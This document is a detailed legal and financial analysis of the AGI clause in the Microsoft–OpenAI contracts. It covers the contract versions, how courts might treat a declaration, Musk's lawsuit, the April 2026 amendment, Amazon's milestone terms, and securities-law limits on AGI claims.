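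Microsoft and OpenAI have published very little about the panel either. OpenAI declined to tell The Verge how it would choose the members (*OpenAI has an AGI problem*). The Decoder noted that there was no public list of members, no set of criteria and no clear definition of AGI. The announcement includes no deadline for a decision and no appeals procedure.

Even the definition that the panel would have used is uncertain. The 2023 profit test depended on the cap on Microsoft's returns, and Piedmont Exedra reports that the restructuring removed that cap. Without it, the test has no figure for a system to reach. The companies could have kept a fixed sum, returned to the 2019 wording or written a new definition.

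In February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement about their own partnership (OpenAI, 2026). They said that nothing between them had changed, including their contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. They did not disclose the definition.

The table compares the three versions.

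| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could declare AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | OpenAI |
| Test | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Added "sufficient AGI": able to generate investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | Not public |
| Who could object | Nobody, in OpenAI's description | Microsoft, by rejecting the method for the profit test | The expert panel, by declining to verify |
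| What Microsoft would lose | Rights to the AGI system, and perhaps to later technology | Exclusive rights, if the AI met the profit test | Exclusivity, research IP and the revenue share |
| What Microsoft would keep | Probably its licence to earlier technology | Unclear | Models and products through 2032, including AGI |
| Could Microsoft build its own AGI? | Unclear | Reportedly not until 2030 | Yes, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology |
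| Main evidence | The contract for the definition, and OpenAI's public description for the rest | Press reports | The companies' announcement |

Microsoft could accept the new clause because much of what it gained did not depend on AGI. Its stake in the restructured company was worth roughly $135 billion, with no cap on its returns. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and nothing in the announcement suggests that a declaration would have cancelled that commitment. OpenAI kept a version of the clause, completed its restructuring, and gained the freedom to develop some products with other companies. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts.

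### What a declaration would have been worth to OpenAI

If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, and all of it counted towards the 20% revenue share, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year. If the panel verified a declaration at the end of 2028, OpenAI would save $20 billion by the end of 2030.

It is reasonable to count all of the revenue, because the companies said in their February 2026 statement that their arrangement had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. OpenAI therefore could not have avoided the payments by selling through Amazon.

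The $20 billion estimate could be too low. The October 2025 announcement gave no date on which the revenue share would otherwise end, so each year it would have continued after 2030 adds another $10 billion. Revenue growth would also raise the saving, to $25 billion if revenue were $50 billion in 2029 and $75 billion in 2030.

The $20 billion figure may also be too high. Money that OpenAI saves in 2029 and 2030 is worth less than money it has in 2028. If each payment were due at the end of the year, a 10% discount rate would reduce the $20 billion to about $17 billion. Microsoft was also paying OpenAI a share of some of its own revenue, and OpenAI's net gain would have been smaller if a verified declaration had ended those payments too. The companies had also agreed to spread OpenAI's payments over a longer period, so OpenAI might still have owed money on revenue from before the panel's decision.

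Microsoft would have lost less than OpenAI saved, because its 27% stake in OpenAI would have risen in value. If OpenAI had saved $20 billion, the stake would have gained $5.4 billion, leaving Microsoft about $14.6 billion worse off, ignoring taxes.

At $10 billion a year, each month of the panel's review would have cost OpenAI about $830 million, and a six-month review would have used up a quarter of the two-year saving. OpenAI would therefore have wanted clear criteria and a quick verdict, while Microsoft would have gained from each additional round of tests.

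None of this estimates the value of the other rights. The end of exclusivity would have let OpenAI sell access to its models directly through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft would also have lost its right to OpenAI's research methods two years early, just when a system that could speed up AI research might have made them most valuable. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models through 2032, and OpenAI would still have had to buy the $250 billion of Azure services.

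Of the contract terms, the revenue share gave OpenAI the most direct financial reason to declare AGI early. The companies removed that reason in April 2026 by making the payments independent of OpenAI's technology.

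## Could OpenAI have declared AGI on the strength of self-improvement?

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI on the grounds that the company's systems had begun to improve themselves. The declaration would probably have been wrong under the 2019 definition, and Microsoft would have had good arguments against it under every version of the AGI clause. But a court might have let even a wrong declaration stand, because the earlier contracts apparently left the decision to the board.

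In a hypothetical case that favours OpenAI, the company has a research agent like the specialist described earlier, very good at programming but mediocre at most work outside AI research. The agent's gains compound even though OpenAI adds no staff or chips. OpenAI's directors vote that the agent is AGI and write to Microsoft that the licence does not cover it.

### The 2019 definition

Microsoft's best argument would have been about the word "most", since the contract required a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Suppose AI research and programming account for 8% of all wages. Even if the agent also beat people at mathematics, data analysis and some other desk work, bringing the total to 20%, it would be far short of half.

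OpenAI's lawyers could also have argued that "most economically valuable work" means the work with the highest value, rather than the greater part of all work that has economic value. Few jobs pay better than AI research, so the agent might qualify on that reading. But the reading is strained, because anyone who meant it would have written "the most economically valuable work". It is also harder to defend after a court filing from April 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can also outperform them at most economically valuable work. An agent that specializes in AI research does not meet the first of those conditions.

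Microsoft could also have pointed out that the definition is in the present tense, so the prospect of a better successor would not count. OpenAI could have answered that the successor was only months away, but Microsoft would then have asked why OpenAI could not wait and declare AGI when that model arrived.

### Would a court have overruled the board?

These arguments would settle the question if a judge could apply the definition of AGI independently. But under the arrangement OpenAI described publicly, its board decided whether AGI had been reached, so Microsoft would have needed legal grounds to get that decision set aside.

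The answer depends partly on which state's law governed the agreement. The Verge's report on the released contract, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, gives the contract's definition of AGI but not its governing law. The natural choices would be Delaware, where OpenAI's companies are registered; California, where they are based; Washington State, where Microsoft is based; and New York, whose law many large companies choose. The basic rules of contract law are similar in all four, although Delaware courts are especially reluctant to add duties that the parties left out.

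Some Microsoft executives thought the clause was "arbitrary and unenforceable" and never wanted to accept it, according to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, which summarises a 2025 Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft accepted it anyway in 2019, when, according to The Information, industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

"Unenforceable" was probably too strong a word. American courts will not enforce a term if it is so vague that they cannot tell whether anyone has broken it or what remedy to give. They are reluctant to find a term that vague in a deal between sophisticated companies, especially after both have acted on the deal for years. Naming a decision-maker also makes a vague term easier to enforce, because a court can check whether the board made a decision without having to define AGI.

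Persuading a judge that the AGI exception was too vague to enforce could also have been risky for Microsoft. If the judge had struck out only the exception, Microsoft's licence would have covered everything, including AGI. But OpenAI could have argued that it would never have sold the licence without the exception, so the licence should fail too.

Microsoft would have had a better chance with the duty of good faith, which US courts read into nearly every contract. When a contract lets one party make a decision that affects the other, that party may not decide dishonestly or arbitrarily. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), New York's highest court applied this rule to a company that runs university entrance tests. A student's combined score had risen by 410 points between two sittings, and the company suspected that someone else had taken the second test. Its contract allowed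 it to cancel scores it had reason to doubt. The court held the company had broken the contract by failing to consider the student's evidence, which included a record of illness at the first sitting. The court ordered the company to consider the evidence properly, but did not decide whether the score was genuine.

OpenAI's directors could have protected themselves in the same way, by studying the agent's results on a wide range of work, including its failures, and recording why they still thought it met the definition. If they had looked only at the self-improvement data, Microsoft could have called the decision arbitrary. Even if Microsoft had won that argument, the board might only have had to meet again and reconsider.

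OpenAI's financial motive would have counted against it, but probably not decisively. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a commercial tenant asked to sublet its space, and the landlord ended the lease to collect the higher rent itself. California's Supreme Court allowed this because the lease expressly gave the landlord that right. OpenAI's position was weaker than the landlord's because its board could end Microsoft's rights only by finding that OpenAI had attained AGI. A strong financial motive would therefore have been evidence about whether the directors really believed their finding.

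Microsoft's case would have been even harder if the contract had given the board "sole discretion". If the trigger had instead been the arrival of AGI, with the board only announcing it, a judge could have examined the system directly.

The burden of proof would have depended on the same wording. In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden has to show that its version is more likely than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Microsoft would normally have had to prove that the board acted in bad faith. But if AGI itself was the trigger, OpenAI would probably have had to prove that its agent was AGI, since it was relying on an exception to the licence. Experts disagree so much about AGI that which party had the burden could have decided the case.

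The time a lawsuit takes could also have helped OpenAI. Microsoft was worried that OpenAI would declare AGI in bad faith, Landymore writes, and it could have sued, but the case might have dragged on. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took almost 27 months to reach a verdict. If Microsoft's case had taken as long and OpenAI's agent had improved every three months, the agent could have been eight generations old by the time Microsoft won access to it.

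Microsoft would therefore have asked for an injunction, a court order to preserve its access until the trial. Judges usually grant one only if the party asking is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. Falling several generations behind would be a good example, so the more convincingly OpenAI described its self-improving agent, the stronger Microsoft's case would have been.

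### The profit test

Under the test reportedly added in 2023, OpenAI's board could have argued that a self-improving agent was able to generate the required profits, about $100 billion for its early investors combined. If the board forecast a profit of $5 billion in the first year, doubling every year as the models improved, the total would pass $100 billion in the fifth year. If profits grew by 30% a year instead, the total would not pass $100 billion until the eighth year.

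Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that the gains compound quickly, which is the most uncertain part of any claim about recursive self-improvement. Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, so it could have challenged that assumption before anyone argued about the agent's abilities.

It could also have objected that most of the forecast profit would come from the agent's successors. If a better model replaced the agent after a year, the agent itself would have earned only $5 billion. Fast self-improvement makes this problem worse, because each model becomes obsolete sooner. OpenAI would have had to argue that "its AI" meant the whole line of models, including models not yet built.

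However, the duty of good faith would also have applied to Microsoft's approval of a method. If Microsoft had rejected every calculation that OpenAI could pass, OpenAI could have brought a claim against it.

In one respect, the profit test was easier for a research agent to meet than the 2019 definition. An agent that could barely do ordinary office work might still save OpenAI tens of billions of dollars in training costs, or invent products worth as much. So under the terms as reported, it could have counted as "sufficient AGI" without being AGI by any common definition.

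### The expert panel

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would have had to convince the expert panel. If the panel had applied the 2019 wording, it would probably have rejected the declaration because the agent could not do most work.

Courts treat an expert's decision differently from a board's or an arbitrator's. An arbitrator can decide a whole legal dispute, while an expert normally decides a specific question of fact and leaves the law to the courts. Delaware's Court of Chancery explained this distinction in *Penton Business Media v. Informa* (2018), a case about an accounting firm that two companies had chosen to settle a disagreement over payments after a merger.

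If Microsoft and OpenAI's panel was expert in this sense, it could have decided how well the agent did various kinds of work, but a judge might still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. Microsoft could then have argued to the panel about the evidence and gone to court over the definition.

If the panel had approved the declaration, Microsoft would have had few ways to challenge it. When companies agree that an expert's finding is final, courts generally accept it even if they think the expert made a mistake. The usual exceptions are fraud, bias and answering the wrong question. The last would have been the most relevant, because a panel that wrote that the agent "will soon lead to AGI" would have answered a different question from the one in the contract, and Microsoft could have tried to overturn its decision on that ground. The same rules would have made it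 hard for OpenAI to challenge a refusal.

Businesses often make large payments depend on a milestone, usually one that an outsider records, such as a regulator's approval or a sales figure. When Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical-robot maker Auris Health in 2019, it promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached certain regulatory and sales milestones. The products missed most of them, and Auris's former owners sued. In 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Johnson & Johnson had not made the efforts it had promised, and awarded the former owners over $1 billion. The case was long and expensive even though the milestones were fairly clear. A dispute about AGI would have had the added difficulty of deciding what the milestone was.

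### How close did OpenAI come?

OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract, but its executives reportedly discussed doing so on narrower grounds than a self-improving research agent. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that they considered declaring it by releasing a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, which summarizes the same Journal report, says Altman and other executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI.

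The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and discussing an option does not mean the executives chose it. The reports also do not give the executives' reasoning. The executives may have thought that an excellent AI programmer could soon automate AI research, which would connect their idea to self-improvement, or that superhuman performance was easiest to show in software.

Either way, the declaration would have been weak under the 2019 definition. Programming is only one kind of work, and an agent that writes excellent code may still choose poor experiments. Even the claim about programming would have been disputable, because OpenAI's agents still failed most coding tasks of one kind more than a year after the Journal's report.

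OpenAI may have found the possibility of declaring AGI more useful than an actual declaration. It was then asking Microsoft to approve its restructuring, and according to Landymore it stood to lose $20 billion in funding if the restructuring failed. Declaring AGI would have given Microsoft a strong reason to refuse, but while a declaration was only a possibility, Microsoft had a reason to offer better terms in exchange for changing the clause. OpenAI was reportedly also considering an antitrust complaint against Microsoft, which would have put similar pressure on it.

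Nadella had said on a podcast that February, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking." The remark stunned some people at OpenAI, because Altman had once called him an "AGI believer".

Nadella had an interest in dismissing a milestone that could lead to Microsoft losing its rights, but his criticism applies well to a declaration based on self-improvement. OpenAI would have chosen the tasks, run the tests on its own computers and decided how much of the progress to credit to AI rather than to new chips. Outsiders could not have repeated the measurements. His criticism is weaker against a system that does most jobs better than people, because customers could see that for themselves.

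### The "Five Levels" paper

Anything OpenAI published about AGI could have helped Microsoft in a dispute. Wired reported in 2025 that an unreleased OpenAI research paper divided AI's capabilities into five levels, and that some people at the company worried fixed levels might limit its ability to declare AGI later. OpenAI told Wired that the levels were an early attempt to describe stages of progress and that the document was not a scientific paper.

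A five-level scale from OpenAI had already become public in July 2024. The newsletter enlightenedspectator lists the first four levels, and Fortune describes the top one:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
5. AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

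Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. Fortune pointed out that it was unclear which level would count as AGI. It might be the fourth, if AI helped invent a cure for cancer, or a sixth level might be needed.

That uncertainty was useful to OpenAI. If the unreleased paper used similar levels, the coding agent that OpenAI's executives discussed would have been at level 3, and the hypothetical research agent at level 4. If OpenAI had published a statement that AGI begins at level 5, Microsoft could have used it to dispute a declaration based on either agent. Even without such a statement, Microsoft could have asked why a system at the fourth of five levels had already reached OpenAI's final goal.

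A published scale would have been good evidence of what OpenAI's researchers thought AGI meant before money depended on the answer. It would not have changed the contract, and a court would have given the contract's own definition more weight. But it could also have helped OpenAI defend an honest declaration. If OpenAI had committed to a demanding set of levels years in advance and then met them, Microsoft would have found it much harder to claim that the board had invented its reasons.

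### Musk asks a court to decide

The only known attempt to have a court decide whether an OpenAI model was AGI came from Musk. He accused OpenAI's board of declaring AGI too late or not at all, whereas Microsoft feared the board would declare it too early.

In his *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco on February 29, Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing, and on other next-generation models. As evidence, he cited GPT-4's scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of a test for graduate students, and its 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers.

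These scores were impressive in 2023 but did not meet the contract's definition. Musk claimed only that GPT-4 was superior to people at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", which is less than most economically valuable work. Passing the bar exam also doesn't show that a model can practise law, and GPT-4 could do very little without someone telling it what to do next. So his argument failed on autonomy as well as breadth. There would at least be a strong case that a self-improving research agent is autonomous.

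Musk's criticism of the board was more persuasive. Most of its members had left after they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen their replacements, who lacked the expertise to recognise AGI and had every reason to put off finding it. These were one side's allegations, and Musk was a competitor who had founded his own AI company the year before the complaint. But he had identified a real weakness in the clause, since a board dependent on Microsoft could have withheld a declaration as easily as one in need of money could have rushed it.

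Musk faced another obstacle because he had not signed the licence. A person outside a contract usually cannot enforce it unless the parties meant to give that person rights under it. Musk relied instead on what he called OpenAI's founding agreement, under which he said OpenAI had promised him that it would develop AGI for humanity's benefit.

Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months after his first complaint, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). In the new complaint, reproduced in legalpdf's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he first asked the court to declare the whole licence void. If the licence was valid, he wanted a ruling that GPT-4, two newer versions of it and OpenAI's next models were AGI. In its April 2025 filing, OpenAI called GPT-4 a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies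 that GPT-4 was not yet AGI.

Musk's lawsuit went to a jury. In January 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, rejected requests from OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss it (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). In March she ruled that the jury would also decide whether Musk had sued in time (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026).

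By then the main issue was whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity. The Information described AGI as ever-present at the trial but never discussed directly. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. This restriction made sense for a trial about broken promises, but jurors did not hear the kind of evidence they would have needed to judge whether GPT-4 was AGI.

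On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The three-year statute of limitations barred two of the claims, and a third also failed (Field, *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether GPT-4 was AGI.

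Microsoft probably would not have lost in the same way, because it could have sued within days of a declaration. The verdict is therefore a poor guide to how a court would have handled a dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI.

Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because substantial evidence supported the jury's finding of fact, according to Tom's Hardware. An appeal on that point would concern when Musk should have sued, not what GPT-4 could do. Willison records that Microsoft and OpenAI had abandoned the AGI clause in April, about three weeks before the verdict.

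## What does an AGI claim change under the contracts in force now?

Since April 2026, a claim that OpenAI has built AGI has probably had little or no effect on what the company owes Microsoft. This is uncertain because the companies have published only a summary of their current agreement. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, and no payment or licence is known to have changed as a result. Such a claim can still matter outside these contracts, because securities and advertising law may apply and customers and investors may act on it.

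### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment on April 27, six months after their previous agreement. The table compares the two sets of published terms.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until a panel verified AGI | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
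| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of some of its revenue | None |
| Where other businesses can get OpenAI's models | Generally only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until a panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Who verifies AGI | An expert panel | Not mentioned |

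OpenAI can no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI, and it gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue. In return, its payments are now capped, and it can sell all its products through Amazon and Google. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights.

Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) puts the unpublished cap at $38 billion, a figure that comes from one unnamed person. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. The end date may also have moved in OpenAI's favour. In February, *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032* (Lahiri, 2026) relayed another report by The Information that the October agreement had extended the revenue share from 2030 to 2032.

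If both reports are right, we can estimate what OpenAI gave up. Suppose its revenue is $50 billion a year and the cap counts payments from the start of 2026. OpenAI would pay $10 billion a year and reach the cap in late 2029. Under the October terms, it would have paid $70 billion by the end of 2032 if the panel never verified AGI, but only $30 billion if the panel verified it at the end of 2028. So the amendment saves OpenAI money unless it could have gotten the panel to verify AGI before late 2029. If revenue instead grew by 50% a year from $50 billion in 2026, OpenAI would reach the cap in mid-2028, and the old terms would have been cheaper only if the panel verified AGI before then.

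An OpenAI executive who was confident of AGI by 2027 might therefore have preferred the old terms. But a declaration could have led to a long dispute, and OpenAI had a more urgent problem because it had agreed in February to develop products with Amazon while Microsoft still had exclusive rights. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, thinks the whole amendment was about letting OpenAI offer its models on Amazon's cloud. If he is right, the two companies dropped the AGI terms while settling an argument about where OpenAI could offer its models.

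Microsoft had its own reasons to loosen the partnership. Foley quotes two analysts at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Wes Miller thought the change might ease regulators' concern that Microsoft was locking customers in. David Berry pointed out that Microsoft could now choose the best models from several developers and was already reducing its dependence on OpenAI by working with Anthropic.

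### Is the AGI clause really gone?

Most observers concluded that the AGI clause had ended, because the companies wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley takes this to mean that the clause is gone. Quartz (2026) explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what each side owes. Willison wrote a little more cautiously that the clause "appeared to end". They were all interpreting the same short announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

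The phrase applies only to the revenue share. The amendment also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive immediately, so a declaration can no longer end its exclusivity. But the October terms also provided that a verified declaration would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The April announcement does not mention those rights.

Microsoft and OpenAI called the new contract an "amended agreement", and terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force. If the terms on research methods and the verification panel both survived, a panel that verified AGI in mid-2027 would still end Microsoft's access to those methods three and a half years early. The limits on computing power that applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before a declaration may also have survived. But the companies may have removed all of these terms and not mentioned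 it in their brief announcement.

Microsoft says in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 30, that it extended its partnership with OpenAI in October 2025 and April 2026, will keep receiving revenue-share payments, and holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure". This description of the partnership does not mention AGI or research methods, so it does not settle what an AGI claim changes under the current contracts. No later amendment is publicly known.

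The best evidence that the clause is gone comes from Brockman, who was in a position to know and told a reporter in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. But his brief answer at a product launch might not have accounted for every remaining term, including any on research methods, the part of the old agreement most relevant to self-improvement.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Under the old Microsoft contract, AGI would have released OpenAI from a payment. Amazon's investment may have included a term under which OpenAI would have received new money for reaching AGI.

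After its initial $15 billion, Amazon could buy the other $35 billion of shares whenever it chose, but a public listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would have required it to buy them. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on February 27, describes that event only as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones". Amazon said it redacted the details because they were not material, meaning not important to a reasonable investor, and were of a kind it treats as confidential.

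For a milestone payment, the contract would have required OpenAI to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, which would have started Amazon's five-day deadline. Late notice would have extended that deadline by the length of the delay. The published text does not mention an expert panel or any other outside judge, although the hidden definition might. Either company could have asked a court in Delaware, sitting without a jury, to force the other to perform.

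Besides the milestone, the purchase would also have required any necessary regulatory approvals, and OpenAI could not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself. The contract has further conditions about commercial agreements and unnamed "Specified Events", but their details are blacked out. The whole commitment would have lapsed at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies' agreement to develop products together ended.

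The Information reported in February that the conditions for the $35 billion could include a public listing or AGI. Sam Altman said of the investment on CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire reasonably took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause like Microsoft's, but the deal could still have an AGI milestone. Altman's statement could be true of a deal that paid OpenAI $35 billion for reaching AGI, because such a deal would not stop at that point.

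Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion. It disclosed on July 31 that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

Under the contract, a Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon bought only about 39% of them in the second quarter, so that purchase was probably voluntary. However, the contract allowed a partial purchase if the law prevented Amazon from buying the rest at the time. The $21.3 billion could have been a second voluntary purchase or a response to the hidden milestone. The companies could also have changed the terms by written agreement.

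Amazon had ordinary reasons to pay early. The contract fixed the price at about $688 a share, so if OpenAI's shares had risen by 20% since February, Amazon could have bought $42 billion worth for $35 billion. It might have got the same price later, but only if the commitment did not lapse first. OpenAI also needed money for computing power, and Amazon stood to get some of it back as a supplier, because OpenAI had agreed to expand its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years.

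The milestone might have been a revenue figure, a product launch or an amount of installed computing power, so none of this is evidence that OpenAI had met an AGI milestone. If it did involve AGI, the companies must have written a definition precise enough to stake $35 billion on, and publishing it would help settle what developers mean by the term.

### Triggers in other companies' deals

No agreement now in force at Anthropic, Google or another leading developer is publicly known to change commercial rights when a model reaches AGI or begins to improve itself. This is weak evidence that no such triggers exist, because most of these contracts are private and a company can disclose that a milestone exists without saying what it is, as Amazon's filing shows.

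Anthropic's thresholds for automated research carry no commercial rights. The company has given a separate trust the power to choose some of its directors. That power was to grow in stages, which the company's announcement of the trust tied to time and to how much money it had raised rather than to what its models could do.

Google owns Google DeepMind outright, so it does not need a licence to the laboratory's models. But in 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, that DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before Google bought it in 2014. Under the reported terms, an ethics board would control the core technology if DeepMind created AGI. Neither company published the agreement, and it is unclear whether any of it still applies.

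The DeepMind arrangement and OpenAI's first contract with Microsoft were made when investors could treat AGI as remote. A buyer today would have to accept the risk that the seller declares AGI during the contract. Few companies would spend billions on a licence that the other side might soon be able to cancel, which may be why Altman was so quick to rule out new deals that end at AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

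OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, at first to a limited group of organisations. At a press briefing, Brockman called it a "generational leap" and wondered whether people would later see it as the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

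*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra met the definition, then added, "I think we're there." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) includes another account of the briefing, by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

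OpenAI's president gave a personal opinion, not a formal declaration for the company. His remarks would probably have had no contractual effect even under the old agreements, because no board vote or panel verdict supported them. Before April, though, such a remark would have alarmed Microsoft, because the board could have followed it with a vote.

No change in Microsoft's payments, licence or access to OpenAI's models is known to have followed the episode, and Amazon had finished paying five weeks earlier. We can't tell from this whether any of the AGI clause survives, because nobody invoked it and we would expect the same outcome either way.

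Neither Fried's nor Siegler's report includes a response from Microsoft. Siegler found Brockman's comments "flippant" and said OpenAI was treating AGI as a marketing term. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still thought AGI had not arrived. As competitors, they had a reason to play down OpenAI's achievement, but their position is consistent with the demanding definitions they use.

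OpenAI's figures also count against a strong version of the claim. A month after Brockman spoke, its agents failed or needed help with more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. A system could fail many of those tasks and still meet OpenAI's looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", because most people could not do them either. The figures would be harder to reconcile with the Charter's requirement of high autonomy, at least for AI research.

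OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework did have consequences. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already delayed the release for more safety testing, and it restricted the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The framework defines the level and sets out what OpenAI should do when a model reaches it. No known policy or contract gives the word "AGI" a similar role.

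Governments did not treat the claim as a trigger either. Brockman said the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but Constantin points out that the review is voluntary and does not amount to official clearance. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. EU law has no category for AGI, though it has one for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which depends partly on how much computing power went into training.

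The launch news more relevant to recursive self-improvement was that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI release. Siegler thinks this would matter far more than an AGI declaration if it continued and accelerated. OpenAI did not report how much the supervision improved Astra or how much of researchers' time it saved, so this shows AI helping to build AI, but not whether the gains compound.

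### What OpenAI can tell investors

Reuters reported in May that OpenAI was working towards a public offering. A company preparing to list its shares has to be careful about claiming AGI, because US securities law applies to its executives' statements as well as its contractual obligations.

The first restriction is on publicity. Before a company files its registration statement, usually an S-1, it generally may not offer shares to the public. The SEC can treat publicity that builds interest in a coming sale as an offer. The rules exempt factual information that a company regularly gives its customers, and most statements made more than 30 days before the filing that do not mention the sale. A product launch will usually fit one of these exemptions. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company went public. Google added the whole interview to its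 prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found the interview had broken the rules.

Claims in the registration statement carry more risk. Buyers can sue if it contains a false statement of an important fact or omits a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The law also protects companies' forecasts less in a first public offering than in later reports, so a forecast such as "we expect AGI by 2028" would need care.

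Brockman's "I think we're there" is an opinion, which is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), investors sued a pharmacy company that had written that it believed its contracts were legal. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

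Suppose OpenAI wrote in its prospectus that it believed it had achieved AGI, and said nothing more. A reasonable investor might assume that OpenAI had compared its models with people across many kinds of work. If it had tested mainly coding and research, or had results showing that its agents often needed help, leaving that out could make the opinion misleading. OpenAI could reduce the risk by stating which definition it used and publishing unfavourable results along with good ones.

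The duty to disclose can also lead a company to admit more than it would like. Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own acceleration threshold. This is a claim about a powerful capability, but it appears in a document meant to tell buyers what might go wrong. Because the company could get into trouble for leaving out such a risk as well as for exaggerating its models' abilities, a statement in a registration document is better evidence than a remark at a launch.

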